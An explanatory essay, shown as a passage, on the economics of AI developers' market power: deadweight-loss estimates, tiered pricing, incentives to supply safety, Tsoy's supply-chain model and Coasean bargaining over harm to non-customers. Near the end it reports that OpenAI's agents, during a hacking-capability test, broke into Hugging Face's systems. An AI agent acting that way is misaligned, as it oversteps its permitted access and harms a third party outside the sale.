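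Cowling and Mueller (1978), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly Power*, argue that a seller facing an elasticity of one would not stop at a small markup, because it would gain by raising its price further. If a company has chosen the price that maximizes its profit, its elasticity must be 1 ÷ L, and the formula becomes ½ × L × revenue, which is half of the company's profit before fixed costs. In the example, the loss is 800, half of the 1,600 profit. For a markup of 6% of the price, the loss is 3% of revenue by this method, compared with 0.18% by Harberger's.

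Cowling and Mueller applied their own method and Harberger's to mid-1960s data on 734 large American companies. Their method gave a loss of about 4% of corporate sector output, and Harberger's gave 0.4%. Their highest estimate, 13%, also counts advertising and after-tax monopoly profits as waste.

Their method is weakest in assuming that companies charge the most profitable price. A company that fears new competitors or regulation may charge less. Demand is then less elastic than its markup suggests, and the markup reduces sales by less than the method estimates. Posner (1974) makes this criticism of Kamerschen in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*. Kamerschen's *An Estimation of the "Welfare Losses"* put the loss at about 6% of national income.

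Posner shows how to check the assumption when independent data exist. Studies of American air travel found that regulation had raised fares by about 66% on average. If that was the most profitable increase, the elasticity of demand had to be 2.5, which is close to the 2.36 estimated in a separate study.

The triangle also takes the seller's actual costs as given, but a protected company may let them rise. Schmitz (2012), in *New and Larger Costs of Monopoly and Tariffs*, studied American industries as they lost their protection from competition. Labor productivity in iron ore and cement doubled within a few years in the 1980s, after foreign competition led to looser work rules. He estimates that such waste had been costing these industries about 20% of the value they added. Frontier developers have rivals and have been quickly cutting the cost of running their models, so the 20% figure probably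 doesn't apply to them.

Economists no longer take Harberger's tiny figure for granted. *How Costly Are Markups?* (Edmond, Midrigan and Xu, 2023) uses a detailed model of American manufacturing and finds that the costs can be large.

### Why the estimate for AI is so uncertain

Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 put its markup at 66–85% of the price, on revenue of $16.29 billion. Cowling and Mueller's method gives a deadweight loss of $5.4–6.9 billion for the six months. Assuming a demand elasticity of one, as Harberger did, gives $3.5–5.9 billion. If the shortage of computing power explains the whole markup, the loss could be zero.

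Harberger's full method would give the stranger answer that Anthropic's prices were too low and that the company was using too many resources, because the method starts from the return on capital and Anthropic made an operating loss in that period. The method's assumption of constant average cost fails when a company has to train a model before it can sell anything. *On the Misuse of the Profits-Sales Ratio to Infer Monopoly Power* adds that accounting margins can mismeasure the Lerner index even when average costs are constant. The error depends on how fast the company grows, how it writes off its investments and when they pay off. All of these are hard to judge for a developer that is growing quickly and replaces its models within months.

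The loss also depends on the shape of the demand curve. Suppose the seller in the example still sells 40 units at 60, but the elasticity is 1.5 at every price, not only at 60. Buyers would then take about 208 units at a price of 20, rather than 80, and the deadweight loss would be about 1,900. Posner considers a straight line more realistic for large price increases, because buyers find substitutes more attractive as the price rises. But cheap AI access might create many uses that nobody has tried yet, and current sales are weak evidence of how many.

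A company-wide markup also hides differences between products. Suppose a developer earns 100 from a small model that it sells at cost and 100 from a flagship with a Lerner index of 0.8. If the elasticity is one for both, the loss is 32, all of it from the flagship. Using the average index of 0.4 for both gives a loss of only 16.

Adding up estimates for several developers causes the opposite error. If Anthropic alone cut its price to marginal cost, it would gain many customers from OpenAI and Google. If all three cut their prices together, they would gain only the additional use that lower prices bring. Cowling and Mueller warn that their total therefore does not measure what society would gain by removing all market power at once.

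### Four changes to the example

The same markup can accompany very different losses, depending on why the seller charges it and how buyers pay. Each row of the table changes one feature of the example.

| | Price per unit | Units sold | Buyers' gains | Profit before fixed costs | Deadweight loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-taking sellers can supply only 40 units | 60 | 40 | 800 | 1,600 | 0 |
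| A seller with a fixed cost of 1,000 just breaks even | 35.5 | 64.5 | 2,080 | 1,000 | 120 |
| A seller charges the highest possible fee, plus 20 per unit | 20 | 80 | 0 | 3,200 | 0 |
| A reseller adds its own markup | 80 | 20 | 200 | 1,200 | 1,800 |

**Limited capacity.** Suppose there are only enough chips to supply 40 units. At any price below 60, buyers want more than 40 units, so they bid the price up to 60 even though every seller is a price-taker. The price, the output and the Lerner index are the same as with a single seller. But the markup is a scarcity rent, and there is no deadweight loss because nobody could have supplied more than 40 units.

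A price-taker and a single seller act differently when a chip is added. A forty-first unit would sell for 59 and cost 20 to supply. A price-taker would supply it, but a single seller would leave the chip idle, because it would earn 39 on the new unit and lose 40 by lowering the price of the other 40 units by 1 each.

Scarcity can also create market power. *A Structural Characterization of Market Power in Electric Power Networks* (2017) derives an upper limit on each electricity producer's Lerner index and shows that markups can be large where one producer dominates and the others have little spare capacity to replace it. AI developers could be in a similar position if they all run short of computing power at once.

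**A fixed cost.** Now suppose that capacity is unlimited but training the model costs 1,000. A seller charging 20 would never recover that cost. To break even, it needs (P − 20) × (100 − P) = 1,000, and the lowest price that satisfies this is about 35.5. The deadweight loss at that price is about 120. So if sales at a single price have to pay for training, only about 680 of the original loss of 800 is avoidable.

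If training cost 1,600, the seller would need the full price of 60 to break even, and none of the 800 could be avoided in this way. If training cost 2,000, no single price would cover it, and the model would not exist unless someone else paid. Yet the model would create gains of 3,200 with 80 units in use. The triangle leaves out models that would be worth more than they cost but that nobody trains.

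**A seller can charge a subscription fee plus a price per unit.** Suppose the example's demand comes from ten identical buyers. At a price of 20, each would take 8 units and gain 320. The seller can therefore charge each buyer a fee of just under 320 and sell units at 20. Buyers take all 80 units, so there is no deadweight loss, but the seller gets almost the entire 3,200. Buyers would have preferred the single price of 60, which left them with 800. If competition pushed the fee down to 100, the ten fees would exactly cover a training cost of 1,000, and buyers would keep 2,200.

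Many AI subscriptions charge a monthly fee and nothing for each use. Under such a plan, buyers in the example would take 100 units, including 20 that are worth less to them than they cost to supply, and the loss would be 200. A limit of 8 units per buyer would prevent this loss, so usage limits can be efficient even though they annoy customers.

Real buyers differ in how much they use the service, which makes the fee harder to set. A high fee drives away light users, while a low one lets heavy users keep most of their gains. The seller may therefore choose a moderate fee and charge more than 20 per unit, which brings back some deadweight loss. Offering several plans reduces the problem, but only if the seller can stop heavy users from choosing the plan meant for light ones.

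Suppose the developer sells only through a reseller, such as the maker of a coding app, that has market power of its own and no other costs. If the developer charges the reseller w per unit, the reseller maximizes its profit by charging (100 + w) ÷ 2. The developer earns the most by setting w at 60, so final customers pay 80 and buy only 20 units. The two companies together earn 1,200, less than the 1,600 a single seller would earn, and final customers are also worse off.

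Double marginalization occurs when a developer and a reseller each add a markup. Competition between resellers removes the second markup. A developer can also avoid it by charging the reseller a fixed fee and selling it units at cost, or by selling directly to customers. A frontier developer that launches its own coding tool may therefore lower prices, even if it also takes business from app companies that depend on its models.

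### Do the profits pay for better models?

So far the example has treated the model as already chosen, but developers also decide how good the next one will be. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) studies this decision for a single seller with straight-line demand, who chooses the number of parameters and the amount of training data. A larger model trained on more data is better, so customers will pay more per token, but it costs more to train, and its size also makes it more expensive to run.

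The running example fits their framework if better quality raises the highest price that anyone will pay. Suppose a new model raises this price from 100 to 120 while the cost of a unit stays at 20. The single seller would now charge 70, sell 50 units and earn 2,500 before training costs, an increase of 900. Its customers would gain another 450. The seller would pay up to 900 for an improvement worth 1,350 to the seller and its customers combined. Price-taking sellers would pay nothing, because their price would stay at the unit cost of 20. Removing the markup would recover the 800, but the better model would not be developed without another source of funds.

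Hao and Merrill also ask whether developers are spending more on training than would be profitable. Trends from Epoch AI show the computing used for training growing fivefold a year. In the default case of Hao and Merrill's model, the growth rate that maximizes profit is at most 4.11-fold a year, so they conclude that training is growing too fast.

This comparison appears to mix two units. The fivefold figure counts computing operations, while the limit of 4.11 applies to dollars. In the same data, a dollar buys about 1.37 times as much computing each year, so fivefold growth in computing means spending grows about 3.65-fold, which is below the limit. This does not affect the paper's warning about a future in which hardware stops improving, because spending would then grow as fast as computing, and fivefold growth would exceed even the paper's most generous limit of 4.66. But the paper's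 model has only one seller, so it cannot show how much developers spend because of their rivals.

Competition to win a monopoly may turn much of the profit into waste. Posner argues that companies will spend on winning a monopoly until the expected profit is gone. If everyone is free to compete for it and their spending produces nothing useful, society loses the profit as well as the triangle. In the example, the loss would be 2,400 rather than 800. The waste would be hard to see in company accounts, because a company that had spent all its monopoly profit on winning the monopoly would report only an ordinary return.

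For AI, the waste might be duplicated training. Suppose a model costs 400 to train and the developer with the best one earns 1,600. Four developers might each spend 400 on nearly identical models, although buyers needed only one. *Roy's Identity and Monopoly Welfare Loss* describes a similar race for a patent but calls the argument extreme. Barriers to entry and dislike of risk may keep some companies out, and a race may also deliver the product earlier. The losers' models also have some value, because customers' ability to switch to them keeps the winner's price down.

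We would expect Anthropic's combination of high markups and operating losses if it were investing in models that its customers will value highly, but also if it were spending heavily to match what OpenAI and Google already offer, so this combination doesn't settle the question. Published accounts don't separate the two kinds of spending, and one training run can serve both purposes.

### What the triangle leaves out

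Deadweight loss does not measure who receives the gains. The subscription fee in the example eliminates the loss but leaves buyers with almost none of the gains. Harberger had planned to discuss redistribution but left it out of his paper.

The figure also takes the product as given, including its safety. The demand curve shows what buyers will pay for the service as they understand it. If they don't know that a model sometimes leaks confidential files, the leaks don't lower the curve. The calculation also leaves out harm to people outside the sale. The measured loss could therefore be zero even for a model that is dangerous to its users and to everyone else.

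Deadweight loss can fall when safety gets worse. Suppose 200 of the fixed cost of 1,000 pays for safety tests, and buyers cannot tell whether the developer has done them. If the developer skips the tests, its lowest break-even price falls from 35.5 to about 31.7. It sells more units, and the deadweight loss falls from 120 to about 69.

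## Would a developer with market power supply the safety its customers want?

Skipping the safety tests was profitable in the last example because buyers could not tell whether the developer had run them. When buyers can tell, the developer can profit by providing any protection that costs less than customers would pay for it.

Market power doesn't weaken a developer's incentive to supply safety when all customers value it equally. Suppose every customer would pay 30 more for a safety feature that costs the developer 10 per customer. A single seller adds the feature, raises its price by 30 and earns 20 more from each customer. If the feature were worth only 5 to each customer, the seller would leave it out, which would also be efficient.

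A seller can supply the efficient level of safety even when customers value it differently, if it knows what each would pay and can charge each a different price. *Screening in digital monopolies* (Dall'Ara and Sartori, 2026) shows that such a seller would supply the efficient quality of a digital good but keep all the gains. The largest AI contracts come closest to meeting these conditions. A bank that spends $10 million a year can negotiate a price for a particular protection. Smaller customers buy on standard terms, so the developer has to choose one level of safety for all of them, even though they value it differently.

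### The marginal customer and the average customer

Suppose a developer has 100 possible customers, each of whom would buy one standard contract. Fifty are hospitals, which value access at 70 and would pay another 30 for a feature that protects patient records. The other fifty are start-ups, which value access at 60 and the feature at 5. Access costs the developer 20 per customer, and the feature costs another 10.

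| | Price | Profit | Customers' gains | Total gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feature, everyone buys | 60 | 4,000 | 500 | 4,500 |
| Feature for all, everyone buys | 65 | 3,500 | 1,750 | 5,250 |
| Feature included, only hospitals buy | 100 | 3,500 | 0 | 3,500 |

If the developer must offer everyone the same service at the same price, it leaves the feature out. Giving it to all 100 customers would cost 1,000 and be worth 1,750 to them, so total gains would rise by 750. But the developer could raise its price only from 60 to 65 without losing the start-ups, which would bring in an extra 500, less than the feature's cost. Most of the benefit would go to the hospitals, and the developer could not charge them more than the start-ups.

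Spence (1975) pointed out in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* that a seller sets its price based on the marginal buyer, who would stop buying if the price rose slightly. The price therefore gives no information about how much quality is worth to inframarginal buyers, who would keep buying at a higher price.

To derive the result, let P(Q, s) be the highest price at which buyers take Q units when the level of safety is s. For a small increase in safety at a given output, the seller can raise its price by the amount that the marginal buyer would pay for the improvement, and it collects this increase on every unit:

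extra revenue = Q × ∂P(Q, s)/∂s

Efficiency depends on what the improvement is worth to all the buyers together, which is the sum of their separate valuations:

extra value = ∫₀^Q ∂P(x, s)/∂s dx

Dividing both amounts by Q shows that the seller compares the cost per unit with the marginal buyer's valuation, while efficiency requires comparing it with the average valuation. In the example, the cost per unit is 10, the valuation of the start-ups, who are the marginal buyers, is 5, and the average valuation is 17.5.

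A seller can also supply too much safety. Suppose the hospitals have their own security staff and value the feature at only 2, while the start-ups have none and value it at 12. With the feature, both groups would pay up to 72. The developer adds it and raises its profit from 4,000 to 4,200, but the hospitals pay 12 more for a feature they value at 2. The feature costs 1,000 and is worth 700 to customers, so total gains fall by 300.

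Which case is more common in AI depends on who the marginal customers are. Hospitals and banks have a lot to lose from an error and may also get a lot of value from access. If so, the average customer cares more about safety than the marginal one, and the developer supplies too little. But if the most enthusiastic users are willing to take risks while cautious companies are still deciding whether to buy, the marginal customer cares more about safety than the average one, and the developer supplies too much. To win over the cautious companies, it might make its agents ask for confirmation more often than most existing users would like.

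The formula holds output fixed, but a developer that adds a feature will usually change its price and sales too. *Environmental Quality and Monopoly Pricing* (Amir, Gama and Maret, 2019) studies price and quality together, and constructs a case in which a monopolist charges a lower price and supplies lower quality than a planner who maximizes total gains would. A low access price therefore does not show that customers are getting a good deal, since the developer may have saved money on protection that most of them would have paid for.

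Amir and colleagues find that a monopolist always supplies too little quality when its price is fixed. Making the service safer earns it nothing extra from existing customers, so it gains only if the improvement attracts new ones. If the developer in the example could not charge more than 60, all 100 customers would already be buying, so it would not spend even 1 per customer on a feature worth 17.5 on average. The same problem could affect a chatbot plan whose monthly price stays the same while the developer replaces the model behind it, although the developer has another reason to keep customers satisfied if they can switch to a rival.

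A regulator that wanted to require the right level of safety would need to know how much customers value safety on average, and market prices don't reveal this. Asking customers doesn't fully solve the problem, because they have reason to understate a safety feature's value if they expect to pay for it and to exaggerate its value if they expect to get it free.

### Selling safety as an upgrade

The developer can do better by offering two tiers: basic access for 60 and access with the safety feature for 90. Start-ups choose the basic tier. Hospitals gain 10 from either tier, but we can assume they choose the safer one, since a slightly lower price would make them prefer it. The developer earns 40 from each start-up and 60 from each hospital, or 5,000 in total. Total gains are 5,500, the highest possible, because the feature goes only to customers who value it at more than its cost.

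This outcome is efficient partly because of the numbers chosen. *Monopoly and Product Quality* (Mussa and Rosen 1978) shows that a seller who cannot tell buyers apart generally has reason to make its cheaper version worse than is efficient. A good cheaper version limits what the seller can charge for the expensive one, because the buyers who value quality most can buy the cheaper version instead.

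Suppose the basic tier includes simple confidentiality controls that cost the developer nothing. Hospitals value these controls at 15 and start-ups value them at 3. If the developer removes them from the basic tier, start-ups will pay only 57 for it, so the developer loses 3 on each start-up. But the basic tier is now worth only 55 to a hospital, less than its price, so the developer can charge hospitals the full 100 for the safer tier. The developer's profit rises from 5,000 to 5,350, while total gains fall by 150 because start-ups lose a protection that cost nothing to provide.

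In Mussa and Rosen's model, the buyers who value quality most still get the efficient quality, but they pay more for it. Other buyers generally get lower quality than they would in a competitive market, and the seller may price out those who value quality least. How far the seller lowers the quality of the cheap version depends on how many buyers of each type there are. If there are many hospitals and few start-ups, the seller can profit by giving up a lot of start-up revenue to charge hospitals more.

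A minimum standard can prevent this kind of damage. *Regulation and Product Quality in a Multiproduct Firm* (1988) finds that such standards raise the quality offered to buyers who value it least, without changing what is offered to those who value it most. A price cap also helps the buyers who value quality least, but it lowers the quality offered to those who value it most. In the example, a rule against removing the free confidentiality controls would restore the more efficient outcome. But requiring the full safety feature in every tier would reduce total gains from 5,500 to 5,250, because start-ups value the feature at less than it costs.

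### Safety trained into a shared model

A developer can offer some kinds of safety to one customer and not another. It can store a hospital's data separately, keep more detailed logs for a bank or give an administrator extra controls. Other kinds are part of the model itself. If a developer trains a model to stay within the limits its user sets, every customer of that model benefits. To sell a version without that training, the developer would have to keep, test and run a second model. Customers and regulators might also object to a deliberately less safe model for people who pay less. Sibly (2007) studies a monopolist in this position, which must supply every group with the same quality for cost or political reasons.

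The cost structure also differs, because the developer pays for the training once, however many customers benefit. Suppose the safety feature in the original example now requires training that costs a fixed amount T and adds nothing to the cost of serving each customer. Hospitals and start-ups together still value the feature at 1,750, so it is worth having whenever T is below that.

If every customer gets the same model at the same price, the developer can raise the price from 60 to 65 and collect an extra 500, so it does the training only if T is below 500. If it could withhold the feature from start-ups, it could charge them 60 and the hospitals 90. That would bring in an extra 1,500, and the developer would be willing to spend up to that much on the training. Tiers would make the developer invest more, but start-ups would go without a feature that they value at 5 each and that would cost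 nothing to give them.

Dall'Ara and Sartori analyze this trade-off for digital goods in general. In their model, a seller pays to develop its best version and can then copy or degrade it for free. Efficiency requires the seller to give everyone the best version and to keep improving it until the cost of a further improvement equals what the improvement is worth to the average buyer. A monopolist invests too little in the best version and may give some buyers a worse one.

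The buyers in the model differ in a number θ between 0 and 1, which measures how keen they are on quality. Quality q is worth g(q) + θq to a buyer, so its value has a part common to everyone and a part that depends on the person. The development cost is c(q), and there is one unit of buyers in total, so the average valuation is also the total. The efficient quality satisfies

c′(q) = g′(q) + average θ

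and the monopolist's best version satisfies

c′(q) = (1 − F(b)) × (g′(q) + b)

Here b is the least keen buyer who gets the best version, and 1 − F(b) is the share of buyers who get it. The monopolist counts only those buyers, and values the improvement to each at what the least keen of them would pay for it. In the two-tier example, the total is 50 hospitals times 30, or 1,500.

They also prove that if a monopolist would degrade its product for some buyers, banning this lowers the quality of its best version. The ban can still help the less keen buyers if the seller keeps serving them. In the example, the result depends on the training cost, T. If T is 400, a developer that cannot offer tiers still does the training, and the start-ups benefit. If T is 1,000, the developer doesn't do the training, and the hospitals lose a protection worth 1,500 to them.

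Safety trained into a shared model may therefore be harder to fund from sales than a separate security product, even when its total value to customers is greater. A developer can partly solve this by offering the safest behavior only in its most expensive model, but then customers who need only a small, fast model go without it.

### When customers cannot see what they are buying

The hospitals will pay 30 more only if they can tell they are getting the feature. Often they can't, because the failures they fear are rare. If a model leaks a file once in 10,000 sessions, a hospital that tries it for 1,000 sessions has about a 90% chance of seeing no leak. Its trial would look much the same as a trial of a model that leaks once in 10 million sessions.

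In the two-tier example, the developer could charge hospitals 90, leave out the feature and save 500. Hospitals that expected this would refuse to pay for the safer tier. The developer might then find it most profitable to sell everyone basic access for 60, even if it would have supplied the feature as promised.

Reputation can solve this problem if the developer has enough future profit to lose. *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality* describes the Klein-Leffler model, in which buyers learn a product's quality only after buying it. A seller that charges only its cost has no future profit to protect, so cheating once is always worthwhile, but a seller that charges more may keep its promises to preserve its future business.

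Suppose that a contract lasts a year and the developer discounts future profits at an interest rate of 20% a year. Supplying access with the feature costs 30, and omitting the feature saves 10. If customers always discover the omission within a year and then leave for good, the developer keeps its promise as long as the price is at least 32. If there is only a 5% chance of discovery each year, the price has to be at least 70. In general, the markup over the cost of 30 must be at least 10 × r ÷ d, where r is the interest rate and d is the yearly chance of discovery.

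Market power can therefore improve safety when customers can't observe it, because a developer caught cheating could lose its markup. But this requires that customers can switch to another seller. If the single seller in the example cheated and customers found out, it could still sell them access without the feature for 60 and earn 40 from each. That is more than the 35 it would earn from each by honestly supplying the feature to everyone for 65, so being found out would not punish it.

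The threat works better when the developer sells tiers, because the developer then stands to lose the hospitals' premium. It earns 60 a year from each hospital if it is honest, compared with 40 after customers discover that it has cheated. At an interest rate of 20%, the lost 20 a year is worth 100 today, so the developer supplies the feature if the yearly chance of discovery is at least 10%. Independent testers could raise that chance, and they would help both the developer and the hospitals by making the developer's promise believable.

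### Tsoy's model of the AI supply chain

Many people use AI through another company's product, so the developer's direct customer is often a business with its own customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this supply chain with one AI provider and several competing firms. In one example, travel agencies use the provider's model as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about cancellations, the agency's reputation suffers or it pays a penalty.

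The provider bears none of these costs directly in the basic model. It still has a reason to invest in safety, because a safer model saves the firms money and the provider can charge them more for access. This is the commercial case for safety in formal terms. The game has four stages:

1. The provider chooses how much to invest in safety.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over its access fee.
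3. Each firm decides how much additional safety training to do for its own product.
4. The firms decide how much to produce and compete for customers.

Tsoy solves the game backwards, since each decision depends on what the participants expect to happen later. In the last stage, a firm's price falls as it and its rivals produce more:

pᵢ = 1 − qᵢ − γ × (rivals' total output)

The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how similar the firms' products are. A firm's cost per unit depends on the safety training behind its product:

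cᵢ = a + b ÷ (kᵢ + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the provider's safety data, including a baseline for the untrained model, and kᵢ is the firm's own safety data. The exponent ρ is below 1 because general data is less useful for a particular firm's work than the firm's own data. The part of the cost that training can reduce is b, and β describes how quickly training reduces it. Each item of safety data costs the provider λₚ and a firm λ.

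#### Why firms may invest too much

Each firm trains until its total safety level, kᵢ + n^ρ, reaches

kₘ = (βbA ÷ λ)^(1/(1+β))

where A is the increase in the firm's profit when its unit cost falls by one. If the provider has already done that much, the firm does nothing. Otherwise, the firm makes up the difference. Extra safety work by the provider therefore replaces work by the firms until they stop doing any of their own.

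The firms generally do more safety training than would maximize industry profit. A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take business from its rivals. Much of the agency's gain is its rivals' loss, so industry profit rises by less than the agency's own. With ten firms and γ equal to 0.5, Tsoy's formulas imply that a cost reduction adds four times as much to a firm's profit as to the industry's. If β is 1, the firms aim for twice the safety level that would maximize industry profit.

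Tsoy also compares the firms' choice with the level that maximizes market welfare, which adds consumers' gains from the product to industry profit. The firms exceed this level only if γ²(m − 1) + γ is greater than 2, where m is the number of firms. Two firms never meet this condition, but ten firms do if γ is above about 0.42. With ten firms, γ at 0.5 and β at 1, the firms aim for a safety level only about 3% above the welfare-maximizing level.

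This measure of welfare leaves out direct harm to consumers, such as the money a traveler loses by following the chatbot's advice. An appendix shows that including this harm can reverse the result. In the ten-firm example, if training can prevent all of this harm, the firms invest too little when the part that no fine or penalty covers is more than about 8% of what the same accidents cost the firm. That threshold is low, so the finding that competition leads to too much safety spending is a weak argument for cutting that spending.

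Safety training lowers a firm's costs, so the firm sells more. If training cannot prevent all the harm, the additional sales bring more of the accidents that remain. The best level of safety spending could then be lower than it would be if consumers suffered no harm.

#### Why the provider may invest too little

One item of the provider's data can reduce the training that all m firms need to do. But the provider pays the full cost and receives only part of the saving through its fees. While the firms still do some training of their own, its best choice is

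n = (h × m × ρλ ÷ λₚ)^(1/(1−ρ))

where h is the share of the firms' savings that the provider captures. With subscription fees, h equals φ, the provider's bargaining power. With fees per token, h is smaller because such fees also discourage the firms from using the model. The choice that would be best for the provider and firms together has the same formula without h. If the provider captures half of the savings and ρ is 0.5, it collects only a quarter of the data that would be best for the group.

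The firms would collectively be willing to pay for more safety, but each negotiates separately after the provider has invested, so the provider doesn't receive the full benefit and invests too little. This differs from Spence's problem because Tsoy's firms are identical, so the marginal customer values safety exactly as much as the average one.

In this range, the provider's underinvestment doesn't make the final products less safe, because the firms make up the difference. It makes safety more expensive, since ten travel agencies each pay to fix a problem that the provider could have fixed once. The outcome changes if the firms do no training of their own, which can happen when there are many of them. Final safety then depends entirely on the provider, whose choice becomes

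n = (h × m × ρβbA ÷ λₚ)^(1/(1+ρβ))

In the ten-firm example, a provider that captures half the savings through subscriptions would invest more than is best for industry profit but less than is best for market welfare.

More competition among the firms does not always raise safety. It gives each firm a stronger reason to outdo its rivals, but it also lowers profits and sales, so each firm gains less from reducing its costs. When γ is small, making the products more similar reduces total safety investment.

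#### What the model implies for regulation

A minimum safety standard for the firms has no effect if it is at or below the level they would choose anyway. A stricter standard makes the firms do more for safety, and the provider does at least as much as before. Tsoy contrasts this with a model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari with one provider and one firm, where weak regulation can reduce safety. The difference comes partly from how the two models treat competition and bargaining, so neither result reliably applies to every AI market.

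A minimum standard for the provider can help even when it doesn't make the final products safer. If firms still do their own training, a moderate standard moves some of that work to the provider, which can do it once for everyone. But a standard that is too strict reduces profits, and firms might stop using AI or the provider might leave the market.

The effect of a subsidy depends on who does the last part of the training. If the firms do it, a subsidy to them raises the final level of safety, while a small subsidy to the provider only replaces some of the firms' work. If the firms do no training, the subsidy has to go to the provider to raise safety. Larger fines for accidents also increase investment in safety, but they reduce profits.

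In the economic model, shifting part of the firms' existing liability to the provider changes neither safety nor anyone's profit, because the provider passes the cost on through its fees. Additional liability can raise safety, but it also reduces the profit from each sale and therefore the scale of the business. The net effect depends on how many accidents training can prevent. These results assume that regulators can measure safety and enforce the rules perfectly, which is a strong assumption when customers struggle to tell a safe AI model from an unsafe one.

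The basic model has one provider, but according to an appendix, rivals and the option to use an open-weight model would mainly lower access fees and leave investment unchanged. With several providers, this result holds only if firms face some obstacle to switching between them, because otherwise competition would eliminate the profits that pay for the providers' safety work. If firms actually switched to an open-weight model, they would lose the benefit of the provider's training, and safety could fall.

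Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. The model covers frequent, relatively minor errors whose number grows in proportion to use and falls predictably with more training data. Tsoy also assumes that these errors add only a little to a firm's costs. A disaster that bankrupted the firm would not fit the model, because the firm's losses would stop at bankruptcy while the harm could be much larger. The results therefore apply to problems like bad advice and offensive chatbots, and they can't support relying on the same market for protection against an engineered epidemic.

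### What customers have rewarded so far

The theory doesn't establish how much real customers will pay for safety. Fradkin found that people kept buying Claude when a cheaper model scored better on a coding benchmark. This shows that they value something the benchmark missed. Safety may be part of it, but so may Claude's style or the trouble of switching. Selling a protection as a separately priced option would provide better evidence, because the number of buyers at each price would show how much customers valued it.

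Surveys in which companies call safety important are weaker evidence of what they would pay for it. Amir and colleagues report that people tend to overstate what they would pay for environmentally friendly goods, and that buyers of organic food often care more about their own health than about the environment. AI customers may likewise be more willing to pay for confidentiality than for a protection that mainly benefits strangers.

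Some indirect evidence suggests that buyers care about how developers handle their data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, lists issues with data retention (keeping records of what customers send to a model and what it returns) for Anthropic's Fable model among the possible reasons for the company's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz also mentions users' dislike of several Opus models, the strength of OpenAI's Astra and a possible seasonal dip, and does not estimate how much each contributed. Revenue still grew by about 45% over the three months, so any loss of customers over data retention was small compared with the growth in demand.

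If some customers did leave because of record retention, they were rewarding one kind of safety, confidentiality. Stored records can leak, so a law firm has good reason to prefer that the developer keep none. But a developer can also use records to detect misuse, so demand for confidentiality may discourage monitoring that protects other people.

Anthropic's safety spending doesn't show how much its customers value safety, because the company doesn't have to limit itself to profitable protections. According to Anthropic's prospectus, a trust with no financial stake in the company can generally elect a majority of its directors, which is meant to help the company balance profit against its public purpose. A developer governed this way could give the hospitals their safety feature and accept 500 less in profit. Mowshowitz doubts that the trust works as a safety body, and thinks the prospectus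 plays down Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety. If the prospectus does play this down, Anthropic may expect investors to see part of its safety spending as a cost that customers won't cover.

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. Yet Mowshowitz describes Anthropic as having struggled relative to OpenAI in the third quarter, which includes the breach and the weeks after it. OpenAI's performance might seem to show that customers care little about safety.

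The breach therefore doesn't seem to have sent large numbers of customers to Anthropic. But the comparison doesn't show how well OpenAI would have done without the breach, and a more capable model may have attracted more customers than the breach drove away. The agents also attacked another company's systems during an internal test, rather than a customer's during ordinary use, so a customer could care a great deal about its own safety and still see no reason to leave.

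## What changes when the harm falls on people who are not customers?

OpenAI's customers had little reason to pay for preventing the Hugging Face breach, and customers generally have little reason to pay for external safety. Suppose a developer could add a filter that stops attackers from using its model to break into hospital networks. A law firm that uses the model gains nothing from the filter, so it would pay nothing for it, and the developer would bear the whole cost.

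In Spence's terms, the marginal customer and the average customer both value the filter at close to zero. A regulator could not learn what the filter is worth even from a perfect survey of customers, because the people who value it are not customers.

Some customers care about strangers and would pay more to a responsible developer. But a law firm that pays 5% extra hardly changes the total risk, and competing firms that pay nothing extra benefit just as much. The firm therefore has reason to leave the expense to others, even if it would vote for a rule that made every customer pay.

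### Bargaining with the people at risk

The people at risk could in principle pay the developer to install the filter. Coase (1960) argues in *The Problem of Social Cost* that if bargaining cost nothing, people would rearrange their legal rights whenever this raised the total value of production. Suppose the filter costs 1 million a year and would save a single hospital 3 million. If the developer may legally sell the model without the filter, the hospital can offer 2 million for it, and both sides gain. If the hospital has a legal right to compensation for attacks, the developer will install the filter rather than pay out 3 million. The developer installs the filter in both cases, and the law affects only who pays for it.

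Coase also argues that both sides cause the harm. In one case he discusses, a man built a high wall that made his neighbor's chimneys smoke, and the nuisance required both the wall and the neighbor's fires. Similarly, an attack on a hospital needs both a capable model and a weak network. If the hospital could secure its network for 200,000, that would be cheaper than the filter, and costless bargaining would lead to the network being secured instead.

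Real bargaining is expensive because the parties have to find each other, explain their terms, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. If a million patients took the hospital's place and each expected to lose 3 without the filter, together they would gain 3 million from a filter that costs 1 million, a net gain of 2 per person. But if it cost more than 2 per person to contact the patients, collect their money and inspect the filter, the bargain would not be worth making.

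Even if the paperwork were cheap, each patient would do better by refusing to contribute and enjoying the protection that others paid for. If the patients instead had the legal right to block the model, the developer would need a million people to agree, and any one of them could hold out for a large share of the gains.

Oates and Baumol (1975), in *The Instruments for Environmental Policy*, conclude that private bargaining is plausible only with small numbers on both sides, and that it is unlikely to work when the victims are a large and diverse group, even if there is only one polluter. AI misuse can be harder to bargain over than the air pollution they discuss. People in a smoky city know they are breathing smoke, but nobody knows in advance which hospital an attacker will choose or who would catch an engineered disease, and some victims may not have been born yet. Several developers also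 sell models that could help the same attacker, so patients who paid one developer for a filter could still suffer an attack that used another developer's model. Even Hugging Face, a single company with money and lawyers, could have bargained with OpenAI before the breach only if it had known it was a likely target.

A merger can sometimes replace a bargain, since a company that owned both the model and the hospital would count the hospital's losses as its own. Coase doubts that this can work for smoke that affects "a vast number of people", and considers government regulation as an alternative. He thinks doing nothing is sometimes best, because officials cost money, respond to political pressure and apply general rules to cases that the rules don't fit. But he thinks regulation is more likely to help when a harm affects many people, as AI misuse can.

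### Can a high price make up for the harm?

Price-taking developers would sell too much of a service that harms people who are not customers, because the price leaves out the harm. Market power reduces output, so the two failures may partly offset each other.

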